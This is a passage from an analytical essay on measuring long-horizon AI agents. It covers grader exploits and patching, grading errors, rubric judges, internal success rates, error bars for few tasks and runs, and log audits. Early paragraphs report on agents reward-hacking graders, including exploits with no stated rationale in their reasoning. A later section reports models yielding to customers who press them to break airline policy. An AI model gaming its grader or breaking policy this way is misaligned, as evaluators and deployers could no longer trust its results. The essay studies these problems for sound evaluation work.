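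The KernelBench tasks share a grader, so one patch protects them all. Terminal-Bench tasks each have their own tests, as long projects usually do, so the smaller improvement on Terminal-Bench is the better guide to what this method would achieve on long projects. The method also needs honest attempts to check its patches against. Zhong and colleagues excluded any task that the solving agent failed four times, which would rule out the hardest long tasks. Checking patches against a single reference solution is cheaper, but on KernelBench it let through a patch that blocked a legitimate way of writing the code. A full ten rounds can take 30 attacks and ten honest attempts per task. Some SWE-Marathon runs cost hundreds of dollars, so a single task could cost thousands.

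Attackers should be able to read the grader's code during the review, even though agents won't see it in the real test. On one KernelBench task, agents with access to the code twice found an exploit that agents without access failed to find in 49 attempts.

Audits after the runs can catch exploits that nobody anticipated, but they depend on what the logs contain. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, Bercovich and colleagues' auditing model caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agents' reasoning, but 44% when it saw only their actions and the results. In models that show their reasoning, Thaman found no stated rationale for 28% of the exploits, so even with complete reasoning, auditors also have to compare the submitted work with what the task asked for.

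## Whether a passing result is useful work

Even when an agent hasn't cheated, its grader may pass a program that nobody would want to use, or fail one that does everything the task asked for. Both mistakes become more likely as the output gets larger.

Suppose a company asks an agent to add a monthly report to its accounting software. As with SWE-Marathon's compiler, the job has many good solutions, and the tests cover only what their author thought of. A competent programmer would also assume that the report should round money the way the rest of the program does, use the existing date functions, and not slow down the payroll run. Few people write these requirements into a task description, so test authors easily miss them. Some qualities, such as whether the next programmer can understand the code, don't show up when a test runs the program.

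This problem gets worse as programs get larger, even if the test author is just as careful. Suppose the tests cover 95% of what a program has to do, and an agent whose work passes them gets each untested behaviour right 99% of the time. A program with 100 behaviours has five untested ones, so about 5% of passing submissions contain a fault that the tests can't detect. With 1,000 behaviours, 50 are untested and the share rises to about 40%. More tests would help, but each one could also reject good work. If each test has a one-in-1,000 chance of rejecting a legitimate solution, and the grader, like the compiler's, gives no credit unless every check passes, 95 tests would fail about 9% of correct submissions and 950 tests would fail about 61%.

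These errors don't move all scores in the same direction. If an agent does good work in a share s of its runs, and the grader rejects a share r of good results and accepts a share w of bad ones, then

score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)w

If a grader wrongly passes 10% of bad work and wrongly fails 10% of good work, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time scores 18%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 82%. Lenient grading mostly raises the scores of weak agents, because they produce more bad work that can be wrongly passed, while strict grading mostly lowers the scores of strong agents.

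### Good work marked as failure

Kirgis and colleagues list two scoring faults that made strong models look weaker than they were. A bug in HCAST, a collection of METR's tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, used confidence intervals for acceptable answers that were too strict, leading to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

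Faults like these can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody is surprised when an agent fails a hard task. They also barely lower a weak agent's score, so a benchmark can seem to work well for years and start giving wrong results only when models become good enough to solve it.

When a benchmark wrongly fails good runs, measures of reliability fall more than average scores do. If a grader fails one good run in ten at random, a perfect agent scores 90% on single runs but passes five times in a row only 59% of the time. In τ-Bench Airline, where agents handle requests from simulated airline customers, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had nearly halved the rate at which frontier agents passed five times out of five.

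### What maintainers would accept

Expert reviewers have mostly found errors in the other direction. In follow-up work from 2025, METR compared automatic scores with judgments of the work as a whole, and agents did substantially worse on the second. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Whitfill and others, which found that project maintainers would not have merged about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. (To merge a change is to accept it into the project's official code.)

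The half of passing solutions that maintainers rejected may still include useful work. Maintainers often ask for changes before they merge a contribution, and benchmark agents can't revise and resubmit as human contributors can. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so their rejection rate for agents means little unless it is compared with the rate at which they would reject similar human patches.

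Time horizons depend heavily on how often maintainers reject human patches. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon on automatic tests, its success rate falls with task length as slowly as Claude Opus 4.6's does on METR's curve, and maintainers would reject half of its passing work at every task length. Less than 50% of its work would then be mergeable even on one-minute tasks, so it would have no 50% horizon. If the same maintainers would also reject 30% of human patches, the agent's passing work is accepted 71% as often as human work, and its horizon measured against that standard is just under three hours. The 30% is invented, and the share of unacceptable work may well change with task length. Still, a moderate discount on passing results can shorten a horizon by a factor of four, because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer.

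### Rubrics and model judges

When tests can't settle whether the work is good, evaluators can use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model scores one by one. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) examined how much it matters who writes the rubric. In one of their two sets of tasks, agents turn 33 real designs from the drawing tool Figma into working websites, the largest with more than 70 screens. Such a site can compile without errors and still break the company's design rules.

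Four experienced front-end engineers wrote a guide to the job and criteria that a judge can check against the log, such as whether the agent put the shared colours and sizes in a file before building anything with them. Three language models from different developers then judged 92 runs with the engineers' criteria and with criteria that a language model had written. Gupta and Chandwani measured the judges' agreement with a statistic called kappa:

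κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zero means that two judges agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The average across pairs of judges was 0.60 with the engineers' criteria and 0.46 with the model's. If the judges had been giving pass-or-fail verdicts and each had passed half the runs, those averages would mean that they agreed on 80% and 73% of runs. Better criteria clearly help, but the judges would still disagree on about one run in five.

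Kappa here measures only how much the three models agree with each other, and they could all miss the same flaws. Gupta and Chandwani therefore also had people compare finished work in pairs. The human preferences reproduced the main division in the ranking, which supports the broad grouping of agents but not the order within each group. A model comparing screenshots with the original designs gave the top two agents similar scores, with 4.27 out of 5 for Codex with GPT-5.2 Pro and 4.19 for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The 0.08 gap is smaller than the 0.28 margin of error on Claude Code's score, and Codex's score comes from only 18 runs.

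The agents receive the engineers' guide too, so a high process score may show only that an agent followed the recommended steps. An agent with a better method of its own could lose marks. This matters less when the employer also cares about the method, as in a regulated business where staff have to cite a source for every statement.

Expert review is the closest of these methods to what an employer would do, but an expert needs hours to read a week's worth of code carefully. A more practical approach is to run the tests on everything and have experts read a random sample of the passes. If an agent passes 300 runs and experts accept 18 of the 30 they read, about 180 of the passes are probably acceptable, give or take roughly 50. The experts should also read some of the failures, because an overly strict grader may have rejected good work.

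### Work with no quick check

The tasks discussed so far produce results that someone can check soon after the agent finishes, but much research does not. A scientist may need months to learn whether a new direction was worth pursuing. Reinforcement learning, which is behind much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is hard to apply when success is slow to confirm.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress is easy to verify, as in rewriting existing software, finding security flaws or making code faster, agents inside AI companies complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do.

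METR's November update tested judgment more directly. Models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. They also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America also reports progress on the design task. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar", while it rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can evidently clear that bar without being useful, so the ratings can improve before the work has any practical value.

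Tasks like these bring back the problem of human graders. METR's researchers are good judges of an evaluation design because they know what evaluations they need, but another laboratory might need something else. These tasks also have no obvious equivalent of a time horizon, because a person can spend an hour or a month on an evaluation design and the extra time may not improve it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

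### Success rates inside the companies

AI developers can also measure how agents do on work that their own staff need done. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November report then estimated how often agents complete research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

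| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that data like these contradict both extrapolations of METR's chart and forecasts of rapid AI progress such as AI 2027. Naam used an extrapolation that estimates METR horizons for newer models from their scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. It gives the strongest models of 1 September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. The central estimates for internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. When Naam matched the estimates to particular models, the ratios were 33 and 41.

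Naam attributes the gap to how people build benchmarks. A test that a computer can grade pass or fail has to be more clear-cut than most real work, even in computer science. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

The companies' own statements support part of this. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says humans remain involved even as some components become automated.

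### How much of the gap is real

OpenAI's success rates make it possible to check Naam's 12 minutes roughly. Treat each band as a single task length in the middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale), and draw a METR-style curve through the two points for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

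The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so he seems to have read the internal data fairly. But two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data.

OpenAI's agents have a time horizon of only a quarter of an hour largely because the threshold is 80% reliability. At 50%, they can handle tasks of more than two hours. The company can still speak of tasks lasting days because it is describing what agents can sometimes do under direction, while the 80% horizon measures what they do alone four times out of five.

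The growth rate also depends on the reliability level. The 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, which fits Naam's argument, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. Evidence beyond the curve also supports the growth at 50%, since agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 3.6 months, so the internal trend at 50% reliability is slower, but not drastically.

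Some of the gap also comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. Kinniment and colleagues give public models 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's 80% horizons have tended to be between a tenth and a quarter of its 50% horizons, so the 80% figure would be about three to seven hours. The extrapolated figure of 26.7 hours is at least about four times as long. If we compare 50% horizons instead, METR's is about 12 times OpenAI's internal one, not 133 times.

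A 12-fold gap is still large, and the two sides don't define their terms alike. OpenAI described its general method in September:

| | METR's horizons | OpenAI's internal success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Mostly timed, using people new to the project | An estimate of how long a human would take |
| Success | Automatic grading against clear criteria | An AI classifier's judgment of the outcome |
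| Instructions | Written to be self-contained | A researcher's own request |
| Human help | None | The November rates count only tasks finished without any |
| Left out | Work that a computer can't score | Tasks whose outcome was uncertain |

The most important difference may be how OpenAI and METR measure task length. In its description, OpenAI doesn't specify whether the person whose time is being estimated already knows the project. If the estimate is for an experienced researcher, and a newcomer would need three times as long, OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours becomes 6.7 hours on METR's scale, and the gap shrinks from 12-fold to four-fold.

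The rule on human help also lowers the internal figures, because it counts only unaided successes. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some interventions probably rescued a failing agent, but others may only have supplied something that the researcher forgot to mention, which a METR task would have stated at the start. The unaided rate is the right one for a company that wants to leave agents alone overnight, but it is too pessimistic for a researcher who checks on the agent every hour.

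Critics have also raised the issue of impossible tasks. A benchmark author normally checks that a task has a solution, but researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work. If a tenth of the requests at every length were impossible, OpenAI's October 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes, and even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of all requests. The measured 80% horizon would then depend more on the requests than on the agent.

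The mix of requests can also change. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. Udinmwen reported that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex inference coding. If a workload went from half checks and half complex inference coding to a quarter checks and three quarters coding, the overall success rate would drop from 52% to about 39%, even if the agents stayed the same. Internal success rates may therefore understate progress, because people give better agents harder work.

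None of these adjustments shows that the gap is an illusion. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, nobody outside the company has checked its classifier, and errors in the classifier could favour either side. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI.

A gap between two hours on one kind of work and 27 on another is unsurprising given METR's own description of its horizons. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, because its human times are for people with little context, its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. In its first time-horizon paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

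Naam's criticism therefore applies most strongly to people who read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they could give an agent at work, and to forecasts that depend on that reading. It is a much weaker argument that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it covers. A company could find out how much of the remaining gap is due to the agents by timing newcomers on a sample of its internal tasks, having experts grade the results without knowing the classifier's verdict, and running the classifier on METR's logs. If the classifier failed many runs that METR's graders had passed, part of the difference between the two sets of numbers would come from different standards of success.

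## Drawing conclusions from few tasks and few runs

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes, and one agent passes 30 of its 100 runs while another passes 35. Whether the second agent is really better depends largely on how many different tasks the runs cover. Long evaluations usually cover few tasks, because both runs and tasks are expensive.

### What runs and tasks cost

The 21,730 runs in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large standardised comparison of agents, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Even at that price, the leaderboard includes only one run of each configuration, as Ndzomga notes in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

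Longer tasks cost far more to run. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), each task takes about an hour and a half and costs about $48 on average. At list prices, one pass through the benchmark costs about $285 with Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, so five passes with Astra would cost about $150,000. Much of the cost comes late in the run, because every step resends a longer history. The third hour accounts for 51% of spending but only 21% of the tasks solved.

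Many groups save money by not repeating runs. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports results on five benchmarks, four with one run per task and the fifth with three.

Adding long tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). But with few long tasks, results depend heavily on each one. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

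### Repeated runs overlap

Score each run 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the agent passes with probability p, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

With enough data, an interval of about two standard errors on either side of the score contains the true rate 95% of the time. Desai and colleagues calculate SWE-Marathon's error bars this way, using the number of runs as the sample size.

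The formula counts a fifth attempt at the C compiler as much as a first attempt at a new task, although we usually learn less from the fifth attempt. An agent that has passed or failed a task four times will probably get the same result again. Even though the runs don't influence each other, later runs on the same task mostly repeat what the first one showed about the agent's ability on tasks in general.

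Nguyen and Fithian measured the size of this effect in METR's data. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and succeeded at the rate the fitted curve predicts for a task of that length.

The standard error can take this into account. Let r be the correlation between two runs by the same agent on the same task. The variance of the sum of m such runs consists of m separate variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p). Dividing by m² gives the variance of the task's average, and averaging over K independent tasks divides it by K:

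SE = √[ p(1 − p) / (K × m) × (1 + (m − 1)r) ]

The last factor is the design effect, which *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. If r is 0, the factor is 1 and every repeat counts in full. If r is 1, the factor is m, which cancels the m in the denominator, so repeats add no information.

### SWE-Marathon's error bars

An agent that scores 30% on SWE-Marathon has passed 30 of 100 runs, five on each of 20 tasks. Its standard error depends heavily on r:

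| Correlation between runs of a task | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the gap between two such agents |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (independent runs) | 4.6 points | 6.5 points |
| r = 0.7 (assumed) | 8.9 points | 12.6 points |
| r = 1 (repeats add nothing) | 10.2 points | 14.5 points |

At r = 0.7, the 100 runs give about as much information as 26 independent ones. This value of r is an assumption, but METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours suggest that it is reasonable. On a third of those tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others. If it had a 50% chance of success in each run of those mixed tasks, r would be 0.67.

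A value of r taken from another study has to measure the same thing as r does here. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 39% between repeated runs, but it calculates this after removing the differences between the tasks' averages, which account for most of r here.

An evaluator who has the results can calculate the standard error from the task averages without guessing r. For example, an agent might attempt 20 tasks five times each and pass all five runs on four tasks, three runs on each of two tasks, two runs on each of another two, and none on the remaining 12. It scores 30%. The standard deviation of its 20 task averages is 41 points, and dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 9.2 points.

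That error bar is right for a claim about the wider class of programming tasks that these 20 represent. A claim about only these 20 tasks needs a different one, as Milletarì and Kundu explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026). For that claim, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, so the error bar reflects only the variation between repeated runs. At r = 0.7, it is 2.5 points. The published formula's 4.6 points is therefore too wide for a claim about the 20 tasks and much too narrow for a claim about the wider class.

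Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent understates the standard error, and more repeats make this worse. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent made 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3. With more runs per task, the incorrect figure keeps shrinking, while the correct one hardly changes because there are still only 20 tasks.

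### A five-point lead

If another agent scores 35%, the five-point gap between it and this agent is smaller than the gap's standard error of 6.5 points, even if all the runs are independent. At r = 0.7, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about ±25 points. Desai and colleagues warn that one or two runs per task can't separate configurations that are close together. Five runs per task can't separate them either if the aim is to generalise beyond the 20 tasks.

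The table's last column is calculated as if the two agents had attempted different tasks. Because they attempted the same 20, an evaluator can instead subtract one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error from the differences. A task that is hard for both agents lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference. If the agents' true success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.9 (also an assumed value), pairing cuts the standard error of the gap from 12.6 points to 5.2. Pairing requires no extra runs, so evaluators should use it whenever they have task-level results for both agents.

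The five-point lead is still within one standard error. Under the same assumptions, an evaluation would need about 170 shared tasks, with five runs per agent on each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Without pairing, it would need about 1,000 tasks for each agent. At $48 a run, the paired evaluation would cost more than $80,000.

For the narrower question of which agent does better on these 20 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 3.5 points, so a five-point gap is only weak evidence of a difference.

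### More tasks or more repeats

Suppose an evaluator can afford 100 runs by an agent that passes about 30% of the time, with r at 0.7:

| Tasks × runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 4.6 points |
| 50 × 2 | 6.0 points |
| 20 × 5 | 8.9 points |
| 10 × 10 | 12.4 points |

If enough tasks already exist, a fixed number of runs gives the most precise average when each run uses a different task. With 20 tasks run five times each, the standard error is 8.9 points. Doubling the runs per task lowers it only to 8.8, while doubling the number of tasks lowers it to 6.3.

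The answer changes if someone has to build the tasks. For a fixed total budget, the best number of runs per task is

m = √[ (cost of a task / cost of a run) × (1 − r) / r ]

If a task costs $8,000 to time, a run costs $50 and r is 0.7, the best number of runs per task is about eight. If 13 configurations share the cost of the task, as they would in SWE-Marathon, that number falls to about two per configuration. A benchmark that many groups will use should therefore spend a larger share of its budget on tasks than a test built for one model.

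Repeated runs are also useful for measuring how reliably an agent does particular jobs. A single run per task can't distinguish an agent that always passes the same 30% of tasks from one that has a 30% chance of passing each task.

Adding tasks to a benchmark makes its scores more precise only if the new tasks differ enough from the existing ones. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each question. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. Software tasks from the same project overlap much less than variants of the same question. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set. Writing ten versions of one long task is therefore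 a poor way to enlarge a benchmark, but taking several different tasks from one codebase may be fine.

### When the usual interval fails

In 2024, Miller recommended that evaluators report standard errors, adjust them when questions are related, and work out in advance how many questions they need. Confidence intervals calculated from these errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small for this approximation. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

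If an agent tries 20 tasks once each and passes none, the estimated standard error is zero, so a confidence interval calculated from it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the agent could never succeed. If the agent passes one task, the interval runs from −5% to 15%, although a success rate can't be negative. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16% with no passes and from 1% to 24% with one.

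The Wilson interval also assumes independent results, so an evaluator can't apply it to SWE-Marathon's 100 runs. A rough alternative is to use the 20 task averages with Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small sample by using 2.09 standard errors instead of 1.96. For the invented agent, this gives an interval from 11% to 49%, compared with 21% to 39% from the published formula. This interval is still approximate, because the task averages cluster at 0% and 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small samples, intervals based on standard errors adjusted for related questions also missed the true rate too often.

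Resampling doesn't make up for a shortage of tasks. A cluster bootstrap repeatedly redraws whole groups of related tasks and measures how much the score changes. When Qiu tried this on SWE-bench tests of 40 tasks from two projects, the 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score 53% of the time. With one project, they never contained it, because redrawing the same project always gives the same score.

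Qiu had more success estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations. Qiu estimated it from ten randomly chosen SWE-bench submissions and widened the ordinary intervals to match, which raised their coverage to 94–95%. A group testing a new agent on SWE-Marathon could estimate r from the published runs in the same way. This assumes the new agent is about as consistent as the old ones, but Qiu found that the correlation varied a good deal between submissions. The correction also failed on pass@16, where intervals on the most concentrated sets of problems covered the true value only 76% of the time.

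### One agent, three success rates

The invented agent's 30% is its pass@1. We can also calculate pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) and pass^3 (three successes in three runs) from its results. The standard method considers every possible group of three runs from the five. If two of the five runs on a task passed, nine of the ten groups contain a pass, so pass@3 for that task is 90%. No group contains three passes, so pass^3 is zero.

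| Passes in five runs | Number of tasks | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| 0 | 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over 20 tasks | | 30% | 39% | 21% |

Calculating these rates from the overall score gives very different answers. If every task had a 30% success rate, pass@3 would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and pass^3 would be 0.3³, or 3%. Evaluators therefore have to calculate both rates for each task and then average them. Cubing each task's observed success rate to get pass^3 is also wrong with so few runs. For a task with three passes in five runs, cubing gives 22%, while counting the groups of three runs in which all three pass gives 10%.

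Pass@1 suits a manager who will hand over a job once and accept the result. Pass@k suits someone who can pay for several attempts and recognise a good one, such as a hacker. A company that runs the same job every night needs pass^k. An evaluator can't estimate pass@k or pass^k for k = 10 from five runs of each task without assuming how the success rate varies between tasks.

Reporting pass@k alongside the average pass rate can show what a change to the model achieved. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Its average pass rate rose from roughly 52% to 61%. The difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and had almost vanished at pass@20. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, without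 enabling it to do many new ones.

### What one success or failure shows

One genuine success proves that the agent can do the task under those conditions, but it is very little evidence of how often the agent will succeed. An agent with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so readers can infer little about reliability from a published success without knowing the number of attempts. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators who can afford it report pass@k for large k, or successes per dollar, alongside such best-case results.

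A single failure leaves almost everything open. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. The invented agent failed all five runs on each of 12 tasks, but its true success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 45%.

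Small samples matter most in tests for dangerous capabilities. Ten failures in ten runs of a hacking task are compatible with a 26% success rate, and at that rate someone who tried 20 times would almost certainly succeed. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 straight failures, or about $14,500 at $48 a run. Even then, the bound applies only to the set-up tested, not to an attacker with better tools.

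If an agent fails 20 different, randomly chosen tasks once each, its average success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 14%, but there may be other tasks of that kind that it can do every time.

### Getting by with fewer runs

A hierarchical model analyses all agents and tasks together, so results from one agent help to estimate how hard a task is for another. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, a task's difficulty depends on the time humans need for it, its task family and a random component. The model gives less weight to additional runs by the same agent because they are partly redundant. But it assumes that one difficulty scale fits every agent, which would be wrong for an agent with unusual strengths. It also assumes that repeated runs are equally correlated for every agent, which would be wrong for an unusually erratic one. With only 20 tasks, there is little data for detecting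 either problem.

An adaptive evaluation starts with some of the tasks and stops once the answer is clear. Checking repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If two agents are equally good and the evaluator tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first result significant at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly declaring one better is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

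How early an evaluation can stop varies widely between benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed evaluations to find how many tasks were enough to tell which of two agents scored higher on the full benchmark. A partial run counted as enough if it rarely reversed the full result, covered every group of tasks and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks and tau-bench 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and for SWE-bench Lite even 95% wasn't enough. Huang treats the full benchmark's result as the truth, so these figures don't show whether the full benchmark had enough tasks to identify the better agent.

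Another way to save money is to run only the tasks that help rank agents. A task that all agents pass, or all fail, doesn't, so Ndzomga kept only those that past agents had passed 30–70% of the time. This removed 44–70% of the tasks. The best subsets ranked at least 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark, even with unfamiliar scaffolds. They predicted scores much less well, explaining 65% of the variation between agents when the scaffold was new. The method works only if the tasks that distinguished past agents also distinguish new ones. It also discards the tasks that no agent has solved, which are the ones that would show a new ability.

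Tests made up of short questions can be cut drastically. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, to within about two points on average from 100 chosen questions, less than 1% of the total. Long-task benchmarks have far less to cut. SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming tasks, had only four in Ndzomga's middle range, too few for the method to work. A benchmark like SWE-Marathon, with 20 tasks that agents mostly fail, might have even fewer.

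Evaluators can also keep every task but cut runs short. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the first part of a run whether it will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. In tests on three benchmarks, each time with an agent left out of the predictor's training data, it saved many steps and tokens while largely preserving scores and rankings. Its accuracy depends on a new agent's successes and failures beginning much like those of older agents. If the new agent recovers from bad starts more often than they did, its score will be too low. A fixed cut-off needs no prediction, but stopping every run on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* after two hours would have lost about a fifth of the solved tasks while halving the bill.

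## Reading the logs and running single real-world trials

An evaluator who can do only five long runs gets just five pass-or-fail results, but also gets a log of what the agent read, wrote and did in each run. The logs may show that a flaw in the test caused a failure, or that a passing run included an action no customer would accept. Some evaluators run open-world evaluations, in which they largely stop counting passes and failures and closely study one agent doing one real job.

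### Turning a log into evidence

Kirgis and colleagues propose a procedure for log analysis that starts with choosing the claim the logs should test. Without such a claim, the analysis can easily become a hunt for anything odd. Someone who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs only a few confirmed cases. These are rare and easy to check by hand, so the search should be broad, even if it raises many false alarms. But finding out whether agents that write their own tests succeed more often requires labelling every run, and labelling errors in either direction will bias the answer.

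The evaluator then checks that the log contains the information needed to answer the question. The evaluator can't tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing its full instructions, which may be split between the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider. The log should also include the grader's input and decision, because the grader may have made a mistake.

The evaluator next writes a rubric by reading some example logs with a general question in mind and narrowing that question to conditions another reader could apply. A language model can then label all the runs, but people should check its labels on a sample that wasn't used to write the rubric. They report the model's precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that it flags).

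Finally, the evaluator compares the labels with the outcomes. If nearly all the reward hacking is in runs that failed, as in the SWE-Marathon audit, it hasn't inflated the score much. If runs with some behaviour, such as writing tests, succeed twice as often as runs without it, the difference is worth reporting. But it doesn't show that the behaviour helped, because agents may write more tests when the task is easy.

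### Twenty-five faulty airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on τ-Bench Airline. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent serves a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. They measured the consistency of 13 models with pass^5. To calculate it, they took all possible groups of five runs of each task, found the share in which the agent passed every run, and averaged these shares over the tasks.

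They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs of failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and judge whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. People checked each task afterwards.

Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents had averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

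This search began with tasks that agents failed, and removing such tasks raises the average score whether or not they are faulty. But the faults are specific, and researchers at Amazon had separately flagged 20 of the 25 tasks. Removing only those 20 would still raise the average to about 34%. It is unknown how the agents would do on repaired versions of the faulty tasks, which might be harder than the tasks that needed no repair.

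In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. The logs show that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly the same pass^5. An airline choosing between the two models would have missed this difference if it had compared only their scores.

The model readers could not have replaced the human check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged nine sound ones, while GPT-5 found 23 and flagged 12 sound ones. Model readers can help decide which tasks people should check, but an evaluator who deleted every task they flagged would lose a large share of the sound ones.

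### Logs too long to read in one go

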